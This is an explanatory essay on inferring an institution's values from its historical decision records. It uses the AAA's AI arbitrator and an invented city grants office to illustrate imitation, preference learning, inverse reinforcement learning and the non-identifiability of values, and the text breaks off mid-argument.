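# Learning an institution's values from its historical decision records

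## What a decision record contains and what an AI is asked to learn from it

Courts, lenders, employers, universities and public agencies keep records of the cases they decide. A decision record holds the facts someone noted at the time of each case and the decision, and often also who decided, when, why, and how things turned out. An institution can train an AI system on its record, or give the system past cases to consult as it works, so that it judges new cases as the institution would. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the institution's values, which its staff have already acted on thousands of times. It is less clear whether anyone can infer those values from the record.

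The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, already offers one such system. The association runs arbitrations, which are private proceedings in which the two sides of a dispute agree to let a neutral person decide it and to accept the decision, called an award. In November 2025 the AAA and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), began to offer an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without witnesses. According to the launch statement from AAA-ICDR (2025), the developers trained it on the association's own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500, though Law360 (2025) gives about 1,400.

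*AI Arbitrator*, the AAA's public page for the service, outlines how a case proceeds. Each side uploads a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on. The software summarises all of it, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline, on which the parties can comment. A human arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them. Finally, the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises where necessary, signs and issues. The parties see the signed award but never the draft or the analysis of the issues.

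In AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, who heads technology at the AAA, says that many legal tools leave the judgment wholly to the arbitrator, whereas this software carries out legal analysis and proposes an outcome, which a human arbitrator must then validate. The value of that validation depends on how carefully the arbitrator reviews the proposal. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that people who review machine recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors, and that arbitrators could slide from judging cases into checking drafts. AAA's *Release Notes* for July 2026 record the repair of a software fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums of money before giving the required feedback on the key issues.

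The service has grown from a very small base during 2026. In March the AAA announced a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's papers and returns a non-binding simulated decision. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported that in mid-May the AI arbitrator still took only construction cases with claims up to $25,000, and that no court had ruled on whether its awards are enforceable. The AAA has since opened it to commercial cases, still limited to two parties and documents only. The July release handled only money claims and offered no binding arbitration in California.

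There is little evidence on how well the system works. The AAA advertises resolution 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The figures available then came from trials and projections. For example, Akin Gump relayed an estimate of 30 to 45 days for a case that usually takes 60 to 75.

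### One line of a record

An invented example makes the parts of a record easier to see. Suppose a city office gives grants for home repairs. Owners apply, an officer reads the file, and the officer awards the money, awards part of it or refuses. The office has kept every application for fifteen years. One line looks like this:

| Part of the line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case facts, *x* | Owner aged 71, lives alone; house built 1954; roof leaks; builder's estimate $9,000; income over the past year $42,600 |
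| Decision, *d* | Half grant, $4,500 |
| Decider, *j* | Officer 3 |
| Date, *t* | 14 March 2019 |
| Reasons | "Just over income limit. Urgent." |
| Outcome, *y* | Inspection after one year: roof patched, leaking again |

The decider can be a person or a panel. The last row is blank for every refusal, because the office inspects only the houses it has helped repair.

Engineers who train a model on lines like this one have to choose what it should predict, which is called the label. The label is usually *d*, but an institution that follows up its cases could use *y* instead. A lender, for example, could train a model on whether borrowers repaid rather than on whether its loan officers said yes. That model would learn what happened after the decisions instead of what the officers decided. Arbitration has no obvious *y*, because nobody goes back a year later to establish who was right about the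 drywall, so the award is all there is to learn from.

The line leaves out a good deal. The form has one box for income, and the officer had nowhere to note that $6,000 of the $42,600 was a one-off insurance payment after the death of the owner's husband. Officer 3 may have visited the house or known that this builder overcharges. March is late in the city's financial year, and officers grow careful when the budget is nearly gone, but the state of the budget is recorded in another file. The officer typed the five words of reasons after making up her mind, and they may not be why she decided as she did. The line also doesn't mention the neighbour with the same roof who rang the office, heard about the income limit and never applied.

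Arbitration on documents has much less of this problem, which is probably part of why the AAA started there. No witness testified, so the model gets nearly everything the human arbitrator had. Law360 describes the collection as "relatively unique" and lists finding other equally self-contained caseloads among the obstacles to wider use. But Gorer points out that arbitration awards are often confidential, so the training data may be incomplete, selective or "institutionally curated". If past awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses, the drafts could favour them too, and outsiders couldn't compare the awards in the training set with those left out.

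### Written, practised and endorsed standards

Suppose the grants office gives a software company ten thousand of these lines and asks for a system that applies "our standard". The phrase could mean any of three things.

The written policy is the set of rules the office has published or issued to its staff. The practised standard is the rule that best predicts what the office decides, whether or not anyone has stated it. The endorsed standard is the rule the office would now affirm through its own legitimate procedure. For a city office, that procedure might be a council vote after a public hearing.

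The widow with the leaking roof gets a different answer from each. The written policy sets an income limit of $40,000 and counts every dollar that came in over the past twelve months, so under the written policy she gets nothing. The practised standard gives her $4,500. The officers have long thought the limit too sharp, and they pay half to anyone less than ten per cent above it, a habit that no document mentions. Now suppose that the council, if somebody put the case to it, would vote that a one-off insurance payment is not income. Without that payment she is at $36,600, comfortably under the limit, and the endorsed standard gives her the full $9,000. (Council members might add that half the price of a roof does not buy half a roof, as the inspector found.)

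A model that predicts *d* will learn the half grant. To put it more exactly, write *P*(*x*) for the practised answer to a case with facts *x*, and *E*(*x*) for the endorsed answer. Training looks for the rule that disagrees least often with the recorded decisions, and by definition that rule is *P*. Given enough data and a good method, the model comes close to *P*, and its rate of error by the endorsed standard comes close to

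Pr[*P*(*x*) ≠ *E*(*x*)],

the share of cases on which the two standards part. Another ten thousand lines of the same kind would bring the model nearer to *P* and leave that share where it was.

This best case assumes that the facts in the record are enough to work out the endorsed answer, and for the widow they are not. In the record, her $42,600 looks the same as $42,600 that another applicant earned in wages, so no rule that takes only *x* as its input can treat the two applicants differently, whatever method found it.

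The gap also makes the most natural test, checking a model against old cases, misleading. If the practised and endorsed standards differ on 8 applications in every 100, and we ignore any disagreement among the officers for now, a model that copies the practised standard perfectly will score 100% when the company runs this test. A model that applies the endorsed standard perfectly will score 92%, so anyone who chooses the higher-scoring model will choose the one the council would like less.

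The AAA tested its system against completed cases before launch. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026) gives the benchmark as human parity, "not theoretical perfection". A fair argument for this benchmark is that parties who go to arbitration have accepted a human arbitrator's judgment, ordinary faults included, so a tool that reaches the same results sooner and for less money would seem to leave them no worse off. It is also hard to see what else the AAA could have tested against, since an endorsed standard would depend largely on votes that nobody has held.

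But parity with past arbitrators measures the practised standard, and a system can reach it while repeating things that the AAA would reject if it examined them. The expert labels and the arbitrator's edits to each draft could bring in something of the endorsed standard if the experts and arbitrators mark what an award ought to say. If they instead mark what a typical arbitrator would have written, they add more of what the old awards already supplied.

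Some users want the practised standard. A contractor who runs the Resolution Simulator before filing a claim wants to know what an arbitrator would decide, faults included, so a forecast that corrected the faults would be less accurate. The parties to a live case, by contrast, want the right award. The AAA warns against confusing the two products, because one helps a single party plan and the other resolves a dispute. Yet according to Quinn Emanuel, the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator. This does no harm as long as the practised and endorsed standards agree, but when they differ, the same reasoning cannot serve both kinds of user well.

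Most institutions that buy such a system are in the same position as the parties with a live case. A city council that automates its grants wants decisions it would stand behind, not a faithful copy of everything its officers have done since 2010. It uses the record because that is what it has available.

### Why institutions use records at all

Software that applied a full set of written rules, instead of learning from past decisions, would still meet cases the rules don't cover, even when the people who wrote them had a narrow subject and plenty of warning. AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) govern only one small service, yet they leave any situation they do not specifically address to the AAA or the human arbitrator. Similarly, the grants policy covers "essential repairs" but doesn't say whether a wheelchair ramp is one. The officers have had to decide that some forty times, and those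 decisions are the only record of the office's view on ramps.

Officers also know things they have never put into words. One who has done the job for ten years can spot an inflated estimate at a glance, but when asked how, she can name only two or three signs. A rulebook based on her answer would contain only those signs. Her past decisions may reveal the others, provided that what she noticed is recorded somewhere in the file.

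The record also already exists, because it accumulates as a by-product of the institution's work. Writing a complete rulebook takes months of meetings and forces quarrels that the institution has been happy to avoid. However, the usable part of the record can be much smaller than the whole. AAA-ICDR says it has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, but its AI arbitrator learned from about 1,500, presumably because such a training set needs disputes of one type with files of one type.

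In AAA's interview, Didia also argues that software can be more consistent than human deciders, who get tired, work under time pressure and have biases. Software, she says, reads every line and can check whether the reasoning is coherent. This is an advantage in new cases, but it helps less with the past awards from which the software learned, because if Didia is right about human deciders, people who were sometimes tired, rushed or biased wrote those awards.

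In practice, institutions use both rules and records. Quinn Emanuel describes the AI arbitrator as applying past decision-making together with a standardised rulebook, and the system also looks up material in fixed collections of documents as it works. Methods differ in how they derive a standard from the cases, and designers have to decide what happens when a rule conflicts with a line of past decisions. With any method, five problems can keep the learned standard from matching the one the institution would endorse.

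- The same decisions fit many different sets of values, so a model can match every past case and still get the next unusual one badly wrong.
- Deciders in one institution disagree with one another, and a model trained on all of them may learn a blend that none of them would defend.
- Some people never applied, and nobody knows how the refused applicants would have fared with a grant, so the record is missing cases and outcomes that a fair test would need.
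- Where deciders treated one group worse than another, a model trained on their decisions can copy the difference even if no column names the group.
- Standards change while the old lines stay in the record, and a model can go on applying priorities that the institution dropped years ago.

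## How a standard is extracted from past decisions

Engineers have three main ways to turn a decision record into a standard for new cases. They can copy the decisions (imitation), fit a score that ranks the preferred case higher (preference learning), or infer what the deciders were trying to achieve (inverse reinforcement learning, IRL). On a record of separate yes-or-no decisions, such as grants for roofs, the three methods use mostly the same arithmetic and differ more in how people interpret the results.

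### Imitation

The input to imitation is a list of past cases, each with its facts *x* and its decision *d*. The output is a function that takes the facts of a new case and returns a probability for each possible decision, Pr(*d* | *x*). Engineers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers *θ* and set those numbers to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. In practice they minimise

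loss(*θ*) = − Σ log Pr<sub>*θ*</sub>(*d*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>),

summed over every case *i* in the record. Confident mistakes are expensive. A model that gave 90% to what the officer in fact did loses about 0.1 on that case, and one that gave it 1% loses 4.6.

In a simplified version of the invented grants office, there are no half grants, and each file records only whether the need for repair is high and whether the owner is behind on property tax. The officers have decided 100 applications for each combination of these facts.

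| Kind of application | Granted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| High need, no arrears | 88 |
| High need, arrears | 50 |
| Low need, no arrears | 50 |
| Low need, arrears | 12 |

A model that can give each kind its own probability will learn 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.12, because those values minimise the loss. Someone still has to choose a rule for turning the probabilities into decisions. If the software grants whenever the probability exceeds one half, it approves all the high-need owners without arrears, although the officers refused 12 in every 100 of them. If it draws lots at the recorded rates, it also refuses 12 in 100, but picks them at random. For the two middle kinds, the record favours neither granting nor refusing.

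Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation does not require assuming the recorded actions were the best ones. This makes the method easy to apply to almost any record, but it also means the method does not separate sound decisions from bad ones.

If each case had only two facts, a table of rates would be enough. For files full of text, engineers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the institution's own cases. The model takes the file as text and outputs the decision as a word, with the same loss as before. Long before language models, psychologists did something similar by fitting a simple weighted sum to a judge's past verdicts, which they call judgmental bootstrapping. A language model can also imitate past decisions from a few cases placed in its prompt, with no further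 training.

### Preference learning

Some institutions rank cases instead of passing verdict on each. A panel might put the season's applications in order and pay from the top until the money runs out. The standard tool for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every case *i* a score *r*(*i*) and assumes that

Pr(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)])).

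The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training takes pairs of cases with the preferred one marked and adjusts the scores to make the marked preferences as probable as possible. The resulting function can score new applications as well as old ones. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The scores can therefore rank applications, but they can't determine the cutoff for payment.

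An office that has only yes-or-no decisions can manufacture pairs by setting each granted application against a refused one. This adds less than one might hope. Take a high-need application without arrears (granted 88% of the time) and a high-need application with arrears (50%), and assume that the officers decided them independently. Among pairs where exactly one of the two succeeded, the applicant without arrears was the winner in

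(0.88 × 0.50) / (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50) = 88%

of cases. Bradley–Terry gives exactly this figure if each application's score is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of a grant. The manufactured pairs return the approval rates in another form, minus the information about how generous the office is overall. A real ranking is worth more, since it also orders applicants who received the same decision and shows who came closest among the refused.

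Pairs can also come from outcomes. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a training set in which each example contains the titles and abstracts of two papers and a label showing which was cited more, relative to comparable work. They trained a model on these pairs to predict which idea would have more impact, then used its scores as the reward for training another model to propose ideas.

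### Inverse reinforcement learning

With IRL, engineers look for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. Researchers developed the method for behaviour in which each action changes the choices that follow, such as driving across a city. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers there estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, which showed how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills. Route recommendations based on it improved a measure of overall route quality by 16–24%.

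Imitation already predicts decisions, so a reward function is worth inferring only if it has some further use. For Rawat and Rust, that use is predicting decisions under conditions the record doesn't contain. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate much, so past purchases can't directly show what buyers would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish buyers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how they would behave under other rates. A grants office might want a similar forecast if the council doubled its budget. The officers would refuse fewer people, but they would presumably give a leaking roof about as much importance as before.

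Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, allows for deciders who usually choose the better action but not always. In a situation *s*, the decider picks action *a* with probability

Pr(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βR*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βR*(*s*, *a*′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. *R* is the reward of an action, including, where actions have consequences, the reward expected from whatever follows. The number *β* measures how closely the choices track the reward. At *β* = 0 the decider picks at random, and as *β* grows the best action crowds out the rest.

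In the simplest version, *R* is a weighted sum of features of the case, and fitting it goes round a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Compute how the decider would behave under those weights.
3. Add up the features that this behaviour would collect, and compare the totals with those in the record.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the record contains more of, lower the others, and repeat until the totals agree.

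Many patterns of behaviour could match the same totals. The method selects the most random of them, as measured by entropy, to avoid adding any regularity that the data do not require. Rawat and Rust explain that the resulting weights also make the recorded actions most probable, which is the criterion that imitation uses. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

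Most of the labour lies in the second step, because the value of a left turn depends on all the turns after it. A grants officer usually has no such difficulty. Whether or not she pays for the roof on her desk, the next application will be the same, so the future adds an equal amount to both options and cancels out. What remains is

Pr(grant | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*R*(*x*, grant) − *R*(*x*, refuse)])).

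This is a logit model, or logistic regression, which economists have used to study choices since the 1970s. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) notes the same reduction for a decider who gives future rewards no weight. It is also the Bradley–Terry formula, with "grant" and "refuse" compared instead of two applicants. An office with a record like this one could use ordinary logistic regression instead of buying IRL software.

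The budget is a possible exception. Late in the financial year, money spent on one roof may not be there for the next applicant, so each decision does affect what follows. A logit model fitted to the whole year would mix the officers' opinion of a roof with their worry about running out of money. Full IRL could in principle separate the two if the record showed how much money was left on the day of each decision, but the invented office keeps that figure in another file.

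The formula has more than one interpretation, and the choice between them affects what the office should do with the fitted model. Economists usually suppose that the officer always picks the option she values more, but that her valuation includes things the file omits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a short proof that this leads to the same formula if the omitted things add an independent random amount to each option's value *v*, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Option *k* then has the highest total with probability exp(*v*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ exp(*v*<sub>i</sub>). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the randomness of the choices corresponds to the spread of those hidden amounts, so a smaller spread means a larger *β*. Other researchers treat the randomness as error, supposing that the officer means to choose the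 better option but sometimes makes a mistake.

The 12 refusals among the strongest applications may have been mistakes, in which case the software should grant all 100. But the officer may have visited those 12 houses and learned that the owners were about to sell. Then the refusals were justified, and software without that information would waste grant money on those houses. The fitted probabilities are the same in both cases, so the office would have to find out another way, such as pulling the 12 files and asking the officer.

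### What the weights mean

The four grant rates of 88%, 50%, 50% and 12% have log-odds of about 2, 0, 0 and −2. Write need as 1 if high and 0 if low, and arrears as 1 if present and 0 if not. Then the logit model

log-odds of a grant = 0 + 2 × need − 2 × arrears

fits all four. High need adds 2 whether or not the owner is in arrears, and arrears subtract 2 whatever the need. Since three numbers (the constant and two weights) reproduce four rates, the fit is a small test of the model. Had the officers granted 30% of the low-need applications with arrears, the last log-odds would have been −0.85, and no choice of the three numbers would have fitted exactly. The engineers would then have needed an extra term for the combination.

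The maximum-entropy IRL loop reaches the same answer by comparing counts. The officers made 200 grants, 138 to owners with high need and 62 to owners in arrears. With both weights at zero, the model would grant half of everything, which gives 100 grants to each group. That is 38 too few for high need and 38 too many for arrears, so the loop raises the weight on need, lowers the weight on arrears, and stops close to +2 and −2.

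A weight of +2 means that high need multiplies the odds of a grant by *e*², or about 7.4. The effect in percentage points depends on where the applicant starts. High need lifts a 12% chance to 50% and a 50% chance to 88%, but another factor with a weight of +2 would lift an 88% chance only to 98%. The weights for high need and arrears cancel, so the officers treat a high-need owner in arrears just like a low-need owner who has paid up. No document states this trade-off, and it is probably the most useful part of the output because council members can look at it and object.

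The weights describe how decisions vary with the recorded facts, and the officers may never have thought in these terms. They may have objected to arrears in themselves, or seen them as a sign that the owner would soon lose the house and the repair would be wasted. Either attitude would produce a weight of −2, but the two would call for different decisions about an owner who is certain to stay even though they are behind on tax.

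The size of the weights is also hard to interpret, because fitting recovers only the product of *β* and the reward. If *β* is 1, high need is worth 2 units of reward, and if *β* is 4, it is worth half a unit. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual convention of fixing the scale at 1 and reading rewards in the resulting units. This is harmless within one office, where the ratio of the weights is the same for any *β*, but it can mislead anyone comparing two offices. Suppose a neighbouring city grants 73%, 50%, 50% and 27%, which gives weights of +1 and −1. Its officers may care half as much about need and arrears, or they may care just as much and apply their views less consistently. These rates are consistent with both explanations. IRL also has more serious ambiguities than scale, since quite different reward functions can lead to identical decisions.

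### A test on academic journals

Most institutional records are harder to learn from than this, because they consist of text and judgments that nobody has reduced to two columns. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tried imitation on one such record, the history of which journals published which research. They covered eight social sciences and sorted each field's journals into four tiers, labelled exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, experts on the team assigned 19 journals to tiers directly. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and published lists of journal quality.

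A language model condensed each article into a "research pitch" of 120 to 150 words that left out the author names, the journal and the findings. Gong and colleagues say the pitches also omit methods, but a sample in their supplement mentions a two-by-two experiment. Each training example paired a pitch with the tier of the article's journal. The training sets held between 2,094 and 5,593 pairs per field, with 4,479 in management. The researchers fine-tuned three fairly small models on each field, computing the loss only on the word that names the tier. All 24 runs together took 72 hours of processor time and cost about $80 in fees, so an institution with a modest budget could do the same.

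The label here is a decision, whereas Tong and colleagues used an outcome. Gong and colleagues object to citations because they build up over years, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are not available to reviewers when they decide. A journal's acceptance of a paper is much closer to what an editor decides.

The test used articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. Each field had 200 articles, except management, which had 120.

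| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Each of the 24 fine-tuned models beat its untuned version, by 35 percentage points on average. The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a useful indicator of their reliability. On the tenth of cases where they assigned the highest probability to their answer, they averaged 94.6% accuracy. The researchers suggest using such models to sort submissions, with low-confidence predictions going to human reviewers, but do not propose replacing peer review.

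In management, people and larger models also attempted the task. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the pitches, with about three raters per pitch, and their majority verdict matched the journal's tier 41.6% of the time. Eleven frontier models available in March 2026 averaged 31.1%, even though their prompt included criteria drawn from experts. These models tended to rate pitches too highly, and six of the eleven never used the lowest tier. The best fine-tuned model, with only four billion parameters, scored 59.2%.

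Gong and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the same management record. They trained models to write out their reasoning before naming a tier, and rewarded them for answers close to the right one. This approach scored 40.3%, above the frontier average but below the models trained by plain imitation, which scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. The researchers suggest that this kind of judgment is largely tacit, so spelling it out in steps loses something.

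This may well be right, but the training reward could also explain part of the gap. An exact answer earned 1 point, a neighbouring tier 0.3, and anything else nothing. Suppose a model gives a pitch a 40% chance of being exceptional, 30% of being strong and 30% of being fair. "Exceptional" is the likeliest answer and would earn 0.49 points on average, but "strong" would earn 0.51 because it has a neighbour on each side. The reward therefore favoured middle tiers in close cases, while the test gave credit only for exact matches. This seems unlikely to explain a shortfall of 15 points or more. The comparison also covers only one field and one training recipe.

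The scores in the table show how often the models agreed with the record, which here is the tier of the journal that published each article. Gong and colleagues call this tier a proxy and "not ground-truth quality". A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly carried out, and careful methods and good writing can get a modest idea into a leading journal. A perfect judge of ideas would therefore be marked wrong on some articles. Every article in the test had been published, so the models never had to recognise work that no journal would accept.

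The comparison with the editors needs care because editors usually read whole manuscripts and reviewers' reports, and here they had only a paragraph. Unlike the model, they also had no practice on thousands of labelled pitches. Their 41.6% covers only the 89 pitches on which the votes were not tied, whereas the model's 59.2% covers all 120. The result shows that a trained model is better than editors at guessing from a short summary where a paper was published, but it does not show that the model is better at judging research.

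Much of the difference may lie in knowing where one tier ends and the next begins. The researchers also showed models two pitches at once and asked for the better one, which doesn't require knowing those boundaries. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose the pitch from the higher tier in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 76.0% for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7% for the best frontier model tested. Guessing would score 50%, so the untuned models could rank pitches fairly well even though they did badly with the four labels. The editors, too, agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tier. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model much about where this field draws its lines, which is a large part of what an institution wants from its record.

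It is less clear what else the models picked up. Specialised journals publish on specialised topics, so a model could do well by learning which subjects tend to appear in which tier. Gong and colleagues reply that the untuned models would then have beaten chance by more, since surface cues were available to them too. That reply is not fully convincing, because an untuned model has had no chance to learn which cues go with which tier. Their other tests point both ways:

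- When they cut the pitches down to 40–60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it must have relied heavily on the wording or detail that had gone.
- When they applied the management models to the other seven fields, the best averaged 37.9% and the rest about 33%. Fields may differ in what makes an idea good, but a model that had learned something general about good ideas would probably have done better.

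### Weights on named values

A journal model gives a verdict without identifying the values behind it, and a weight on arrears refers to a column in a file. Council members argue about hardship, fairness and care with public money, which the file doesn't record as columns. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the methods above to assign weights to values that people have named in advance.

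The first step is to define what each value means in practice. People compare two action sequences on one value at a time and give a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one serves that value than the other. A neural network then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a score for that value from these comparisons. In the grants office, residents might compare two past awards only by how much hardship each relieved. The office would have to collect these judgments separately because its record contains none.

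The second step applies maximum-entropy IRL to the decider's behaviour, with the value scores as the features:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>(*s*, *a*) + …

Here *R*<sub>1</sub> might score how far an action relieves hardship and *R*<sub>2</sub> how well it protects public money. The output is a short list of the weights the officers had been using, say 0.6 and 0.4, which a council could read and vote to change. Residents may define "hardship", but how much it counts against protecting public money still comes from the practised standard.

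The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they had set. In one simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions, balancing professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people even at great personal risk). For an agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the method returned 0.601 and 0.401, and it was about as accurate for the other five agents. When the researchers compared random pairs of action sequences, the learned and true functions gave the same sequence the higher score more than 99% of the time.

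In the other simulation, drivers crossed a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced every driver's routes, apart from ties between equally good ones, but it sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so weight could shift between efficiency and sustainability without changing the route. Similarly, in a grants office, the poorest applicants may often have the worst roofs. A council could then receive weights for poverty and urgency that fit every past decision but misstate how much the officers cared about each.

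For real institutions, these simulations mainly show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, and the simulations were designed to meet those assumptions. The simulated agents combined their values in a fixed weighted sum, and the comparisons were taken directly from the true scores, without human error. The second step used each agent's actual rule of behaviour instead of a sample of its decisions, which is equivalent to having an unlimited record. A real office has a limited number of files, officers who waver, and residents who may disagree about what hardship is.

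Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far their results extend to real data, and that their method assumes a shared understanding of each value. They are looking for a real domain with enough data for a harder test. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of the problem by sorting agents into groups with different value systems, but its tests also use artificial environments.

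## Why a record fits many different sets of values

Suppose that the invented grants office exists to keep people from losing their homes, and that all repairs cost the same. Its officers pay for a repair when

(believed chance that the repair prevents homelessness) × (benefit of preventing it) ≥ cost.

Put another way, they grant an application when the believed chance reaches a threshold, which equals the cost divided by the benefit.

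The officers refuse a repair to an owner whose true chance of becoming homeless without it is 0.3. They may have judged the chance correctly and have a threshold of 0.4, which means they value preventing homelessness at 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times the cost of a repair. Or they may have a threshold of 0.2, and so value it at 5 times the cost, but wrongly believe that the chance is 0.15.

More cases may not reveal which values an office holds. Suppose officers have a threshold of 0.2 but always estimate an application's chance at half its true value. They will grant exactly those applications whose true chance is at least 0.4. Officers who estimate chances correctly and have a threshold of 0.4 will grant the same applications, so the two offices will produce identical records. Their values are not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine them.

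This ambiguity doesn't matter to an office that only wants to copy its past decisions, but it does matter to one that wants software to decide better than its officers did. Suppose the city buys a program that estimates the chances accurately, and engineers combine its estimates with the values they inferred from the record. If they inferred 2.5, a repair with a chance of 0.3 has an expected benefit of 0.75 times its cost, and the software rejects it. If they inferred 5, the expected benefit is 1.5 times the cost, and the software approves it. The two decisions differ for every application with a true chance from 0.2 up to 0.4.

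Economists have the same problem. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) use the example of a judge who decides on bail. They note that an analyst who is free to choose both the decision-maker's beliefs and preferences can explain any pattern of choices by supposing that the decision-maker was indifferent between the options. Their method takes the preferences as given and works out which beliefs would fit the choices.

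A limited budget is a third possible explanation for the refusal. Suppose the officers judge chances correctly and have a threshold of 0.2. In one year 100 applications pass it, but the budget covers only 30. The officers fund the 30 with the highest chances, all 0.4 or above, so the owner at 0.3 gets nothing. An engineer who assumes that the officers could have granted every application will infer a threshold of 0.4 and wrongly conclude that they thought the other 70 repairs were not worth funding. If the council then tripled the budget, software using that threshold would leave most of the new money unspent. The officers' ranking of the applications still reflects their values, but the cutoff was set by the budget.

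### Any values fit, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in its most general form. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner *p* is whatever turns those scores into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy *π*, the full list of what the person does in each situation:

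*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy *π* completely but still has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = *π*. This holds because *p* can be the planner that outputs *π* whatever reward function it receives. Watching the person therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

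The second half of the theorem is that for any planner able to produce *π*, some reward function makes it do so. IRL software can therefore return an answer under many different assumptions about how officers decide, so getting an answer is no sign that the assumption was right.

The data do not exclude a planner that ignores its input, even though it looks like a cheat and Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. They describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, all of which fit any policy perfectly. Each pair amounts to a claim about the grants office.

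| Planner | Reward function | Claim about the office |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs *π* regardless of the reward | 0 for everything | The officers value nothing and are following habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever *π* does, 0 for anything else | The officers valued every decision exactly as they made it, and have never made a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever *π* does, 0 for anything else | The officers reliably do the opposite of what they value |

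Opposite values can produce the same action in ordinary ways. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only four tens would beat, Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. If she wants money, she may have reasoned that four tens are unlikely. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, she may have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to match the bet, so an observer would have to know her reasoning to tell which she had.

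This ambiguity matters when an agent acts on the reward function it has inferred. Regret is the difference between the best the agent could have achieved and what it did achieve, measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result from Everitt and colleagues: if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the agent does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible. For a single choice between granting and refusing, with scores from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 2, and an agent that tossed a coin would have an expected regret of at most 1. So an agent that has observed the officers perfectly, but assumes nothing about how they decide, cannot guarantee a better result than tossing a coin.

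Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue as follows:

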